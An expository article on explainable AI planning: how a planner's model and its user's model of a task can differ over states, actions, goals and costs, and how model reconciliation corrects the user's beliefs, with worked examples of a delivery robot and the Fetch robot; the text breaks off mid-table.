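# When an AI planner and its user hold different models of a task: disagreements about goals, actions, states and costs

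## What a planner believes and what its user believes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, called planners, that work out in advance which actions will lead from a given situation to a goal. A planner starts from a written description of the initial situation, the available actions, the cost of each action and what must be true at the end. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, ideally at the lowest total cost. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), the field began around 1966 with the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The robot, Shakey, planned using STRIPS, a program the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971. A simplified form of the STRIPS notation is still commonly used to describe planning tasks.

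Most plans have a user who judges them by their own beliefs about the task, such as a rescue commander watching a robot move through a damaged building or a dispatcher checking a delivery schedule before approving it. Where those beliefs differ from the planner's description of the task, a plan that is best by that description can look wasteful, impossible or pointless to the user. Someone can then correct the user's beliefs, which researchers call model reconciliation, have the planner choose a plan closer to what the user expects, or change the planner's description if it is wrong. All three require the user's beliefs and the planner's description to be stated precisely enough to compare.

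### How a planner describes a task

The basic unit is the fluent, a statement that is true or false in each situation, such as "the door is locked". A state specifies whether each fluent is true or false. Planners usually store only the true ones and treat the rest as false. Aiello and Georgievski use a toy example with three fluents, which allow 2³ = 8 states: a person is inside the house, the door is locked, and the person has the keys. At the start, the person is inside the locked house without the keys, and the goal is to be outside with them. The goal doesn't mention the door, so it can be met with the door locked or unlocked.

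An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. To compute the next state, the planner checks that the preconditions hold, removes the fluents the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. Fetching the keys adds "has the keys", which satisfies the precondition for unlocking the door. The person then unlocks the door and walks out. These three steps form a plan, which is a sequence of actions where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal is true after the last one.

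This apparatus is unnecessary for eight states, but the number of states doubles with every added fluent. The number of actions grows quickly too. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million ways to load one container onto one truck at one location. Describing the task with fluents lets the planner generate states as it needs them. The simplest version, classical planning, also assumes that the planner knows the starting state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it.

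The usual language for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee under Drew McDermott wrote it for a 1998 planning competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. The manual, by Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, confines the language to the "physics" of a task, meaning what exists and what actions do, and leaves out any advice on how to find a plan. PDDL splits a task into a domain description, which holds the general actions, and a problem description, which holds the particular objects, starting state and goal. Walking out of the house might look like this:

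```
(:action exit
  :parameters (?p - person ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (inside ?p) (not (locked ?d)))
  :effect (not (inside ?p)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders that the planner replaces with actual people and doors. Any fluent not listed in the effect, such as who has the keys, stays the same.

### Plan cost, and why it depends on the model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the paper from which much of the later work descends, put all this in a compact form. A planning model is

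$$M = \langle \langle F, A \rangle, I, G \rangle$$

where $F$ is the set of fluents, $A$ the set of actions, $I$ the starting state and $G$ the goal. Each action $a$ in $A$ carries a cost $c_a$ along with its preconditions and effects. The cost of a plan $\pi$ is then

$$C(\pi, M) = \begin{cases} \sum_{a \in \pi} c_a & \text{if } \pi \text{ leads from } I \text{ to } G \text{ in } M \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

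A plan is optimal in $M$ if no other plan has a lower cost there. The authors write $C^*_M$ for that lowest cost.

The second argument, $M$, matters because changing one line of the model can change which plan a planner should return, as the house example shows. In the lecture notes, the action for leaving requires only that the person is inside, not that the door is open. If every action costs 1, the plan in the notes (fetch the keys, unlock, leave) costs 3. It is not optimal, because people in that model can walk through locked doors, so fetching the keys and leaving works and costs 2. Adding the missing precondition, as in the PDDL version above, makes the two-step plan fail, so its cost becomes infinite and the three-step plan becomes the best available.

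### In what sense a planner believes anything

People who work with planners freely say that a robot "believes" a corridor is blocked. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that this way of talking is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what is known about a machine's state. On a conservative reading, a classical planner believes a statement if the statement is in its model, so we can find out what it believes about doors by reading the part of the model file about doors. Using "believes" in this sense doesn't imply that the planner is conscious or understands anything.

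Unlike a person, a classical planner can't be undecided, because it treats every fluent not listed in its starting state as false. Someone who has never thought about whether the back door is locked has no belief about it, but a planner whose starting state doesn't list the door as locked treats it as unlocked.

The file can also be wrong. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, treat a planning model as a set of assertions about a real application. They call the model consistent if at least one interpretation makes all its assertions true, and accurate if the assertions are true of the application it is meant for. The house model without its precondition is consistent, because a world where people leave through locked doors is coherent, but it is inaccurate because real houses don't work that way. McCluskey and colleagues warn that a planner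 with an inaccurate model will produce flawed plans or none at all.

That warning is a little too strong as a general rule, as their own definitions show. A model can contain a false action that never interferes with solving any problem the planner faces, and then nothing goes wrong. An inaccuracy matters to a given plan only if it affects that plan. Some inaccuracy is also unavoidable. Fox and Long (2003), who extended PDDL to handle time and numbers in *PDDL2.1*, point out that every model of a physical system simplifies it.

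A disagreement between a planner and a person does not by itself show who is mistaken. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that the robot's model "need not be the ground truth", and that the robot can explain itself only in terms of what it believes to be true.

### Whose model, and of what

"The user's beliefs" can mean several things. In the same authors' search-and-rescue setting, a robot explores a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on a map drawn before the disaster. Suppose rubble has blocked corridor A, so the fluent "corridor A is clear" is false.

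| Whose description, and of what | Symbol | Is corridor A clear? |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's model | $M^R$ | No. The robot has run into the rubble. |
| The commander's own view of the world | $M^H$ | No. A fire crew has radioed the news to her. |
| What the commander thinks the planner is working from | $M^R_h$ | Yes. She assumes the robot still has the old map. |
| The planner's estimate of what she thinks that is | $\widetilde{M}^R_h$ | No. Its records wrongly show that she received the robot's latest scan. |

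The robot takes a detour through corridor B. The commander and the planner correctly agree about the rubble, but the detour surprises her because she expected the robot to head for corridor A and have to turn back. The planner doesn't explain the detour because it estimates that she already expects it.

Whether a plan makes sense to the user depends on $M^R_h$, the model she attributes to the planner, which we call "the user's model" for short. Her own view of the world, $M^H$, matters more when she has a job to do in the same plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) says that $M^R$ and $M^H$ are meant to be "executable", meaning that the robot or the person can carry out what they allow. The models each party holds of the other are models of expectation, and may allow things the other cannot do. The notation varies across the literature, and the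 2017 paper uses $M^H$ for the human's approximation of the planner's model, which the later work calls $M^R_h$.

Researchers often merge the last two rows of the table, reasonably, because the planner only ever has an estimate of the user's model. But the planner then cannot detect its own errors about the user. As a partial remedy, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that if an explanation fails to satisfy the user, the planner can infer that its estimate of the user's model is wrong and seek more information.

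With the models separated, the trouble takes one line to state. The planner has a plan $\pi$ that is optimal in its own model, so that $C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$, but

$$C(\pi, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

Suppose the route through A takes 5 moves and the route through B takes 9. In the planner's model, A has infinite cost, so B is the best route. In the user's model, B takes 4 more moves than necessary. If she also thought that the robot's map showed B as impassable, the plan would have infinite cost in her model and seem impossible. These differences can arise without any mistake by the planner. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that people can be just as surprised when a toddler makes an optimal chess move.

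### Treating a person's beliefs as a planning model

All of this assumes that a person's beliefs can take the same form as the planner's file, fluent by fluent and precondition by precondition. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that this is an idealisation. They note that the planner has no direct access to the human's model and would have to learn it, and that the learned model might have a different form or level of detail. They then assume the model is available in PDDL so that they can concentrate on generating explanations.

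A planning model of the user is easier to defend as a description of what she expects than of how she thinks, since hardly anyone carries a list of preconditions in their head. However the commander reasons, she expects some routes and not others, and a planning model with corridor A marked as clear predicts which. A later survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), takes a similar view. In it, the mental model is the version of the problem that the system believes the user is operating under, and it could equally be a graph or a logic program.

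A second assumption in the 2017 paper seems to me-free readers of the mathematics like a technicality and is probably the shakier one.

The assumption is that the user reasons as well as the planner does, so anyone who holds the right model can see which plan is optimal in it. This is reasonable for a floor plan with a few corridors, where people can pick out the shortest route by eye, but not for a problem with 45 million loading actions. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan within a given length is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A user could therefore accept all of the planner's model and still doubt an optimal plan. The 2020 survey treats helping such a user as a separate task, which it calls inference reconciliation.

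### Explanation as soliloquy

Planners could explain their plans long before anyone wrote down a model of the user. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) describes one of the more careful systems. A user asks why a step is in the plan, and the system answers with a logical proof that the step is necessary. In one example, the plan is to e-mail a photo from a phone. Opening the album is necessary because it puts the phone in album mode, which selecting a picture requires. Selecting the picture is necessary because pressing "send by e-mail" requires a selected picture. Pressing "send by e-mail" is part of sending the picture, which the problem specification demands. The proof stops there because Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues regard the specification as the "unquestionable" reason for any plan.

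If the planner is sound, every such explanation is correct with respect to the planner. The proof shows that each step contributes to the plan, but it starts from premises the user may not share and does not compare the plan with the one the user had in mind. For example, the user may think the phone is already in album mode, or may have expected a text message.

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues called earlier plan explanation a "soliloquy" because the planner explained its decisions in terms of its own model, on the assumption that this would also help the listener. As examples, they cite work by Kambhampati from 1990 and by Sohrabi and colleagues from 2011, and their later overview adds the photo-sending system. They allow that a soliloquy can help an expert "debugger" who knows the planner's internals, but they consider the assumption completely unrealistic for most other people.

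The criticism is fair but can be overstated. A user who did not know that selecting a picture requires album mode learns it from the proof, so a soliloquy can correct a belief by accident. But a planner that explains this way cannot tell which premises will be new to the user. The 2020 survey makes the point more mildly than the 2017 paper did. It describes every explanation as information about the planner's model, and the model of the user as a way to filter out what that user does not need.

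How much the filter matters depends on the audience, and Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three in the survey. The end user works alongside the system or is affected by its plans. The domain designer writes the model, for instance for a customer-service conversation system, and may know little about search. The algorithm designer builds the planner itself and wants to see how the search ran, which would be of little use to the other two. Model reconciliation is for the end user. The survey marks it "n/a" for the domain designer, presumably because the designer's beliefs and the planner's model ought to be the same. But designers can be wrong about a model they wrote, and the survey also describes a tool that applies model reconciliation when a designer's model turns out to have no solution, or to have solutions the designer did not expect.

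## How the two can differ about states, actions, goals and costs

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a loading dock to a laboratory. Route A goes through an atrium and takes two moves. Route B goes through a canteen and then the mail room next to the lab, and takes three. The user, a technician waiting in the lab, has a model in which every move costs 2, so A costs 4 and B costs 6. She expects the robot to take A, but it takes B.

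Any one of four differences between the planner's model and hers would be enough to produce this.

| Kind of difference | What the planner's model contains and hers does not | Cost if the robot starts by A | Cost by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The atrium is blocked | infinite | 6 |
| Action | Entering the atrium requires a badge, which costs 3 to fetch | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 6 |
| Cost | The move into the atrium costs 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 |
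| Goal | The robot must also visit the mail room, and end at the lab | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 6 |

In the last row, a robot that starts by taking A reaches the lab at a cost of 4, and going to the mail room next door and back adds another 4. If it takes B instead, it passes through the mail room on the way to the lab.

From the lab, all four cases look the same. The robot arrives after three moves at a cost of 6, when the technician thinks 4 would have been enough. The gap is always 2 because both costs come from her model, which is the same in every row. So the size of the gap can't help anyone work out what caused her surprise.

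There may also be more than one cause. If each of the two moves along A costs 3.5 in the planner's model, A costs 7 and the planner picks B. If the technician corrected only one of those costs in her own model, A would come to 5.5, still less than B. To find out more, she would have to ask, or change something and watch. If she hands the robot a badge at the dock and it then takes A, the lack of a badge was the obstacle.

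*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity on a real wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the arm can't pour from a thermos into a mug. The robot may have no record of that type of object, or it may have a record of the type but not have located this one. It may never have learned to pour, or its records may show that a precondition is unmet because it is not holding the thermos. The user may also be mistaken, with nothing preventing the action. The system uses a language model to compare the wording of the question with each set of the robot's records in turn, until it finds a match that explains the problem.

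The team tested these explanations on 24 short episodes, running each three times. With access to the records, the system was right every time about objects the robot had not located, and about 79% of the time about unmet preconditions. The same language model did considerably worse when it had only the camera image and a general description of the robot. The test was small, and the images came from one institute's rooms. Still, the result is consistent with the dock example, since the scene alone leaves several causes open.

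### Where the differences come from

Disagreements about the state usually start when one party has observed something the other has not. In the search-and-rescue setting, everyone begins with the same blueprint of the building. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, point out that a disaster can open paths as well as close them. In their worked case, the robot's best route runs along a path that the commander thinks is blocked, while rubble has closed the route she expects it to take. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues mention long interactions during which the world gradually changes from what someone last knew, and smart rooms where people may never see the readings from the many sensors around them. Sometimes the machine has missed something. In an example from Besch and colleagues, a user can see a greenish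 cup that the robot has not detected.

Differences about actions often come from limits of the machine that a user has no reason to suspect. Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that moves up and down, must tuck in the arm and lower the torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Chakraborti and colleagues used it as their main example in 2017 and included a photograph of a Fetch whose head had fractured in such an accident. To move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who thinks the robot can simply drive doesn't expect it to tuck its arm, so that step looks wasted to her.

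NASA's Perseverance rover has many more such limits. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the program that decides when the rover will carry out the activities its science team requests. Instruments must be warm before they can work, so the scheduler adds periods of heating that the team did not request. The battery charges only while the rover sleeps, and its charge must never fall below a set minimum. Some activities also require the drill to be stowed. The scheduler leaves out any requested activity for which it cannot meet all these conditions.

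In one sample schedule, the rover used the most energy on heating its drive system (about 836,000 watt-seconds) and its arm (about 583,000). The largest use other than heating was keeping the rover awake, at about 11,000. A scientist who added up only the activities on the request list would conclude that the rover had plenty of energy to spare.

The rover is also a real example of the two models differing about costs. Preheating takes longer in the cold, so an activity that needs it uses more energy at colder times of day. A user who assumes a drive always uses the same energy could reasonably think a late start wastes the morning.

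A cost can also represent a preference, and then no measurement can settle what it should be. Perhaps a building manager set the cost of entering the atrium at 6 to keep robots away from visitors, while the technician counts only distance. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, designed their method for this sort of disagreement. They assume that the user and the planner essentially agree on the actions, objects, starting state and goal, but differ over constraints, preferences and how to measure a plan's quality. They credit David Smith of NASA with the observation that questions about mission plans often arise from differences in preferences. In *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), Smith argued that planning for missions such as the Mars Exploration Rovers has to begin before people have fully worked out their goals.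 If so, the user may have no settled costs to compare with the planner's.

 

The planner's goal can differ from the user's because the user left something out. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a household robot asked for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of a cupboard. The user wanted good tea and either forgot to say so or never imagined that the robot would use anything else. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it in the robot's model without achieving what the user wants. By that definition, nearly every short request is misaligned, because people leave out requirements they consider obvious, such as making the tea with water.

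In the tea example, the planner's goal leaves out something the user wants, whereas in the dock example it includes something the user doesn't know about. One kind of difference also leads to another in the tea example. The user pictures the robot climbing a ladder to reach the good leaves, but this robot can't climb ladders. This mistake about the robot's actions affects what she thinks she needs to say about the goal. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often real users leave out something that matters.

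### What the user notices

A user can object to a plan because it seems impossible, too costly, or aimed at the wrong thing. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) lists much the same doubts: that the plan cannot be executed, that it misses the goal, or that a shorter one exists. The cost function from the previous section gives an infinite cost both to a plan that cannot be executed and to one that misses the goal, although to the user these are quite different complaints.

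In the dock example, all four differences make the plan seem too costly, even the difference about the goal, because B gets the robot to the lab. This changes if the technician has the extra belief instead of the planner. Suppose the planner now has the simple model, so the robot takes A.

| What the user believes and the planner does not | How route A looks to her |
|---|---|
| The atrium is blocked | Impossible |
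| Entering the atrium requires a badge | Impossible, since the robot has not fetched one |
| The move into the atrium costs 6 | Too costly, at 8 against 6 for B |
| The robot must also visit the mail room | Aimed at the wrong thing |

So the complaint depends on who holds the extra belief as well as on what the belief is about. The complaint does rule out some causes. A disagreement about finite costs can never make a plan seem impossible or make it miss the goal, and a disagreement about the goal can't stop an action from being executable. Differences about states and actions can produce any of the three complaints, including that the plan misses the goal, even when both parties agree on the goal. Suppose they agree that the robot must visit the mail room, and it already did so this morning without the technician knowing. The planner sends it straight to the lab by A. She thinks the plan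 leaves out the mail room because she doesn't know this fact about the starting state.

A plan can also mislead an observer while it is being carried out. After two moves along B, the robot is in the mail room. Anyone who sees it there may conclude that it has come to deliver letters, even if it took the detour only because the atrium is blocked.

The direction of the difference may also explain a remark by Agrawal and colleagues about the rover, that when a scheduler puts an activity in an invalid place, the user can usually infer from the schedule which constraint is missing. The user knows the constraint and can see the schedule break it. When an activity is absent, the constraint responsible is in the scheduler's model, and the user has no bad placement to examine. Several constraints may also conflict only in combination, like the two moves at 3.5. The largest such combination the team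 had met in realistic rover plans involved three constraints.

Some differences cause no complaint. Suppose the technician thinks a burst pipe has closed the atrium, but it is open and the planner chose route B because the robot has no badge. B is the best route in both models, so she accepts the plan, and a planner that compares the plan's cost with the best cost in her model finds nothing to explain. The next day someone leaves a badge on the robot. It heads into the atrium, and she runs to stop it because she still thinks the atrium is closed.

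A true but partial correction can leave a user in a similar position. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine telling the Fetch user only that the arm must be tucked before driving. The robot's plan is now the best one in her model, so she accepts it. If she later learns that the torso must also be low, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will think the plan lacks a step and reject it, even though it was correct all along.

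A user can also make the reverse mistake and ask about a difference that doesn't exist. Besch and colleagues call this a false divergence. For example, a user might ask why the robot can't pick up the thermos when it can. The researchers' system replies that the action is possible, so the user at least knows to look for the problem elsewhere.

### Listing and counting the differences

Chakraborti and colleagues break each model into elementary statements so that they can handle all these disagreements in the same way. For each fluent $f$, a model may contain the statements "init-has-$f$" and "goal-has-$f$". For each action $a$ and fluent $f$, it may contain "$a$-has-precondition-$f$", "$a$-has-add-effect-$f$" and "$a$-has-del-effect-$f$", where an add effect makes the fluent true and a del effect makes it false. Each action also has a statement giving its cost. The function $\Gamma$ maps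 a model $M$ to the set $\Gamma(M)$ of all statements that hold of it.

Part of the technician's model looks like this:

```
init-has-at-dock
init-has-atrium-clear
goal-has-at-lab
move-dock-atrium-has-precondition-at-dock
move-dock-atrium-has-precondition-atrium-clear
move-dock-atrium-has-add-effect-at-atrium
move-dock-atrium-has-del-effect-at-dock
move-dock-atrium-has-cost-2
```

The differences between the two models are then the statements that belong to exactly one of the two sets, written

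$$\Gamma(M^R)\,\Delta\,\Gamma(M^R_h).$$

If the atrium is blocked, this set contains one statement, "init-has-atrium-clear", which is in the technician's model but not the planner's. The badge adds one statement to the planner's side, "move-dock-atrium-has-precondition-has-badge". The errand adds "goal-has-mail-room-visited". Both models already include the action of fetching the badge and track whether the robot has visited the mail room. The disagreement about cost takes two statements, because the planner's model has "cost-6" where the technician's has "cost-2".

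Two models of even this small task could differ on any of 184 statements, not counting those about costs. The task has eight fluents: the robot's presence in each of five places, whether the atrium is clear, whether the robot has the badge, and whether it has visited the mail room. Seven actions are enough to describe it. That makes 8 possible statements about the start, 8 about the goal, and 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 about preconditions and effects. Most of these would be absurd, such as a rule that entering the canteen requires being in the lab.

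The mapping requires both models to have the same actions. If one party doesn't know about an action, Sreedharan and colleagues add a dummy version of it to that party's model, with preconditions that can't be satisfied. A user who doesn't know about an action can therefore never expect the robot to take it. As in any classical model, a fluent that is left out counts as one the user believes is false, so the mapping can't record that she is undecided.

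The number of differences depends on how the models are written. In PDDL, with placeholders for locations, the Fetch user's model lacks three lines that the robot's has: two preconditions for driving and one effect of tucking. $\Gamma$ works with specific moves, such as the move from location 1 to location 2. With two locations there are two moves, so the three lines become five differences. With ten locations there are 90 moves, and the same lines become 181 differences. The user has no more to learn when the count is 181 than when it is three, so counts are only comparable between models written in the same way.

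### Turning every difference into a difference about the start

The four kinds of difference may not all be mathematically necessary. Sreedharan and Bercher show that any two models in the simple STRIPS notation that use the same fluents and action names can be rewritten to differ only in their starting states. They do this by adding, for each disputed statement, a new fluent that acts as a switch.

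Take the badge. Both models now share a single description of the move into the atrium:

```
(:action move-dock-atrium
  :precondition (and (at-dock) (atrium-clear)
                     (imply (badge-rule) (has-badge)))
  :effect (and (at-atrium) (not (at-dock))))
```

The new line requires a badge only if the fluent "badge-rule" is true. That fluent is true in the planner's starting state but not in the technician's, and no action changes it, so the robot still needs the badge in the planner's model but can still drive straight in according to hers. Similarly, the goal requires the robot to have visited the mail room if "mail-rule" is true. An action has a disputed effect only when the matching fluent is true.

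The rewriting gives each disputed statement one switch, so the number of corrections stays the same. If three corrections make a plan optimal in the user's original model, three corrections also make it optimal in the rewritten model, and each one translates back into the original terms. The rewriting takes time polynomial in the size of the two models.

The idea builds on *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024), which defines a PDDL domain with a single action, "apply", and moves all the rules of a task into its starting state. A fact such as "(pre pickup_A clear_A)" records that picking up block A requires block A to be clear. To apply an action, the planner looks up its preconditions and effects among these facts. Any classical task can take this form once all its placeholders are filled in, though this can make the description exponentially larger. Haslum and Corrêa's construction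 leaves the goal as a goal, while Sreedharan and Bercher's switches also cover disputed parts of the goal.

The rewritten models need implications and conditional effects, which simple STRIPS notation lacks. Sreedharan and Bercher also assume that every action costs 1, so their proof doesn't cover disagreements over cost. One could perhaps imitate a cost of 6 by making the robot take extra steps whenever a switch is on, but that would need its own proof.

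The result shows that a program that can handle disagreements about the starting state can also handle disagreements about actions and goals. Sreedharan and Bercher present it as a way to simplify their own constructions, and it is not a discovery about people. A technician who hears that "badge-rule is true" learns nothing until someone translates it. The rewritten models treat the badge rule and a blocked atrium alike, as facts about the start of one task, but she would probably treat them differently. The atrium may be clear tomorrow, while the rule will most likely still apply, and she will use it to predict other trips.

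Some evidence suggests that the form of a correction matters to people. Sreedharan and colleagues report from earlier work that people sometimes interpret theoretically equivalent explanations differently and tended to prefer explanations about the effects of actions. That work did not compare original models with rewritten ones, but it is a reason not to assume that people will understand two corrections the same way just because they are equivalent for a planner.

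### Having the right model and still disagreeing

The disagreements so far have all come from differences between models. Krarup and colleagues name a second source: a user whose model is right can still doubt a plan because her reasoning is limited. Suppose the technician's model matches the planner's exactly, and she knows that the robot must visit the mail room. She takes her usual route, A, and adds a trip to the mail room next door at the end, without noticing that route B already passes through it. Her plan costs 8, while the best plan costs 6.

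Telling her that the robot has to visit the mail room wouldn't help, because she already knows that. She needs to see the two totals side by side. For this reason, Mechergui and Sreedharan separate differences in knowledge from differences in reasoning. They also add differences in vocabulary, where the two parties describe the task in different terms.

With only two routes to compare, such an error is easy to put right. Plans for larger tasks are much harder to check. To show that a plan is not optimal, one cheaper plan is enough. To show that it is optimal, one must rule out every cheaper plan. If a plan has 22 steps and ten actions are available at each step, there are more than $10^{21}$ shorter sequences. Planners have ways to avoid checking them one by one, but a person reading the plan has little chance of confirming that it is the best. Sreedharan and Bercher cite a proof that checking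 whether a given plan is optimal is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. (This is thought to be easier than finding out whether a plan of a given length exists at all, because the plan in hand limits how long the alternatives can be.)

Even the planner can't always check whether a plan is optimal in hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) states that optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. It therefore questions whether explanations should depend on optimal plans.

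Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing for users who reason less well than the planner by requiring only that the plan's cost in the user's model be within some margin of the best. With a margin of 3, the technician would accept B without explanation, because it costs only 2 more than A. This is a sensible way to represent someone who doesn't notice small inefficiencies, but it is less suited to someone who has miscounted and is sure she has found a lower-cost plan.

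The wording of a question rarely shows which problem the user has. Krarup and colleagues had 15 people ask questions about plans from three scenarios, to test what users ask when they know the model well. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and the most common type, with 75, was why the plan included a certain action at all. A Fetch user who asks why the robot tucked its arm may not know that driving requires it, or she may know but not have made the connection. Krarup and colleagues also report that users in a project to automate drilling at first mostly asked general questions to check their understanding of the model. Once they trusted it, they were more likely to ask about particular actions and the alternatives to them.

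The planner's reasoning, rather than the user's, may fall short. Perseverance's processor is so slow that the scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. An early placement can therefore leave no room for a later activity that would have fitted in a different arrangement. A scientist who knows every constraint may be right when she says that her activity would have fitted.

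## Explaining a plan by correcting the user's beliefs

When a user doubts a plan because she is mistaken about the task, the planner can keep the plan and correct her. It seldom has to correct everything. The technician who wonders why the robot came through the canteen needs to know that the atrium is blocked, but she doesn't need the robot's records of every other door in the building. Model reconciliation is the problem of finding corrections that make the plan the best one according to the user's corrected beliefs.

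### What counts as an explanation

The problem has three inputs: the planner's model $M^R$, the user's model $M^R_h$, and a plan $\pi$ that is optimal in the planner's model. Let $D = \Gamma(M^R)\,\Delta\,\Gamma(M^R_h)$ be the set of differences between the two models. Each correction settles one difference in the planner's favour, either by adding a statement that the user's model lacks or by removing one that the planner's model lacks. For any set of corrections $E \subseteq D$, write $M_E$ for the user's model once she has accepted them all. In the definition that Sreedharan and colleagues gave in 2021, $E$ explains $\pi$ if

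$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{and} \quad C(\pi, M_E) = C^*_{M_E}.$$

The plan must be optimal in both the planner's model and the user's corrected model. Every correction comes from $D$, so the planner tells the user only what its own model contains.

Such a set always exists, because the planner can correct every difference and make the user's model identical to its own, in which $\pi$ is already optimal. The difficulty is finding a smaller or better-chosen set.

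Chakraborti and colleagues asked for less in 2017. Their original definition required only that the plan look less wasteful than before:

$$C(\pi, M_E) - C^*_{M_E} < C(\pi, M^R_h) - C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

By that standard, a planner has explained a detour if the user first thinks it wastes four moves and ends up thinking it wastes three. She would still believe there is a shorter route, so the later definition seems better for someone who asks "why this plan?".

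Often she asks something narrower: "why not that one?" The plan she has in mind is the foil, written $\hat\pi$. To answer her, the planner needs corrections after which $\pi$ reaches the goal in her model and

$$C(\pi, M_E) < C(\hat\pi, M_E).$$

Answering a question about a single foil usually takes fewer corrections, because the planner only has to show that $\pi$ is better than that one alternative. Suppose two short corridors lead to a room, rubble the commander doesn't know about blocks both, and the robot takes a longer route. If she asks only about the east corridor, one correction is enough. If she asks "why this plan?", the planner must mention both corridors, since otherwise the one it left out would still look better than the robot's route. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting the user name one or more foils and then raise further ones after each answer. The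 commander may still hear about both corridors, but only if she asks about both.

The book also replaces the $<$ with $\leq$, which matters when two plans have the same cost. The 2021 paper treats "why this plan?" as the more demanding question, so that an answer to it also explains why the plan was chosen over any particular foil. This holds with $\leq$ but can fail with $<$, because another plan may have the same cost as the optimal one, as happens with the Fetch robot.

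### The Fetch robot, step by step

If each action costs 1, Fetch's plan for moving a block (pick up, tuck, drive, put down) costs 4, and the plan its user expects, without the tuck, costs 3. She knows that the robot can tuck its arm, and that it can crouch, meaning lower its torso, but her model lacks three facts:

- the tuck rule: driving requires a tucked arm;
- the crouch rule: driving requires the robot to be crouched;
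- the side effect: tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

There are eight combinations of these facts that she might have learned.

| What the user has learned | Cost of the robot's plan in her model | Lowest cost in her model | Is the robot's plan optimal for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | No |
| Tuck rule | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Crouch rule | infinite | 4 | No |
| Side effect | 4 | 3 | No |
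| Tuck rule and crouch rule | infinite | 5 | No |
| Tuck rule and side effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Crouch rule and side effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The tuck rule is enough by itself. Once she knows it, her three-step plan fails at the driving step. Any working plan must now include tucking, which brings the cost to 4, the same as the robot's plan. Neither of the other facts is enough alone. If she learns only the crouch rule, she thinks the robot should crouch instead of tucking. If she learns only the side effect, she still sees no reason for the robot to do either.

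The table also shows how she can come to reject the plan again. If she learns the crouch rule after the tuck rule, the robot's plan has infinite cost in her model, and her best plan is to tuck and crouch separately, at a cost of 5. If she then learns the side effect, the robot's plan becomes optimal in her model again.

The planner could have avoided this by telling her the crouch rule and the side effect, the pair that both the 2017 and 2021 papers give. Her model would then lack only the tuck rule, and adding it would change neither cost. Both papers note that this stable pair does not contain the tuck rule, the only correction that was enough on its own. But the table contains another stable pair, the tuck rule and the side effect, so a planner that has already told her the tuck rule only has to mention the side effect before she hears about crouching.

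The papers' pair of corrections also leaves two plans tied. A user who knows the crouch rule and the side effect, but not the tuck rule, can ask why the robot doesn't simply crouch. In her model, picking up the block, crouching, driving and putting it down costs 4, the same as the robot's plan. The planner has answered "why this plan?", because the robot's plan is optimal in her model, but she needs the tuck rule to have a reason to prefer tucking to crouching.

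### Four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare explanations by four properties. An explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model, and concise if it contains few corrections. Computability is how easily the planner can work it out. Monotonicity is the stability that the tuck rule lacked: no further true correction can stop the plan from being optimal. In symbols, $E$ is monotonic if

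$$C(\pi, M_{E'}) = C^*_{M_{E'}} \quad \text{for every } E' \text{ with } E \subseteq E' \subseteq D.$$

Since $E$ is itself one of the sets $E'$, every monotonic explanation is complete.

They then define four kinds of explanation:

- A plan patch explanation gives every difference about the actions in the plan.
- A model patch explanation gives every difference there is, so $E = D$.
- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest $E$ that is complete.
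- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest $E$ that is monotonic.

| Kind | Complete? | Concise? | Monotonic? | Easy to compute? | Corrections for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
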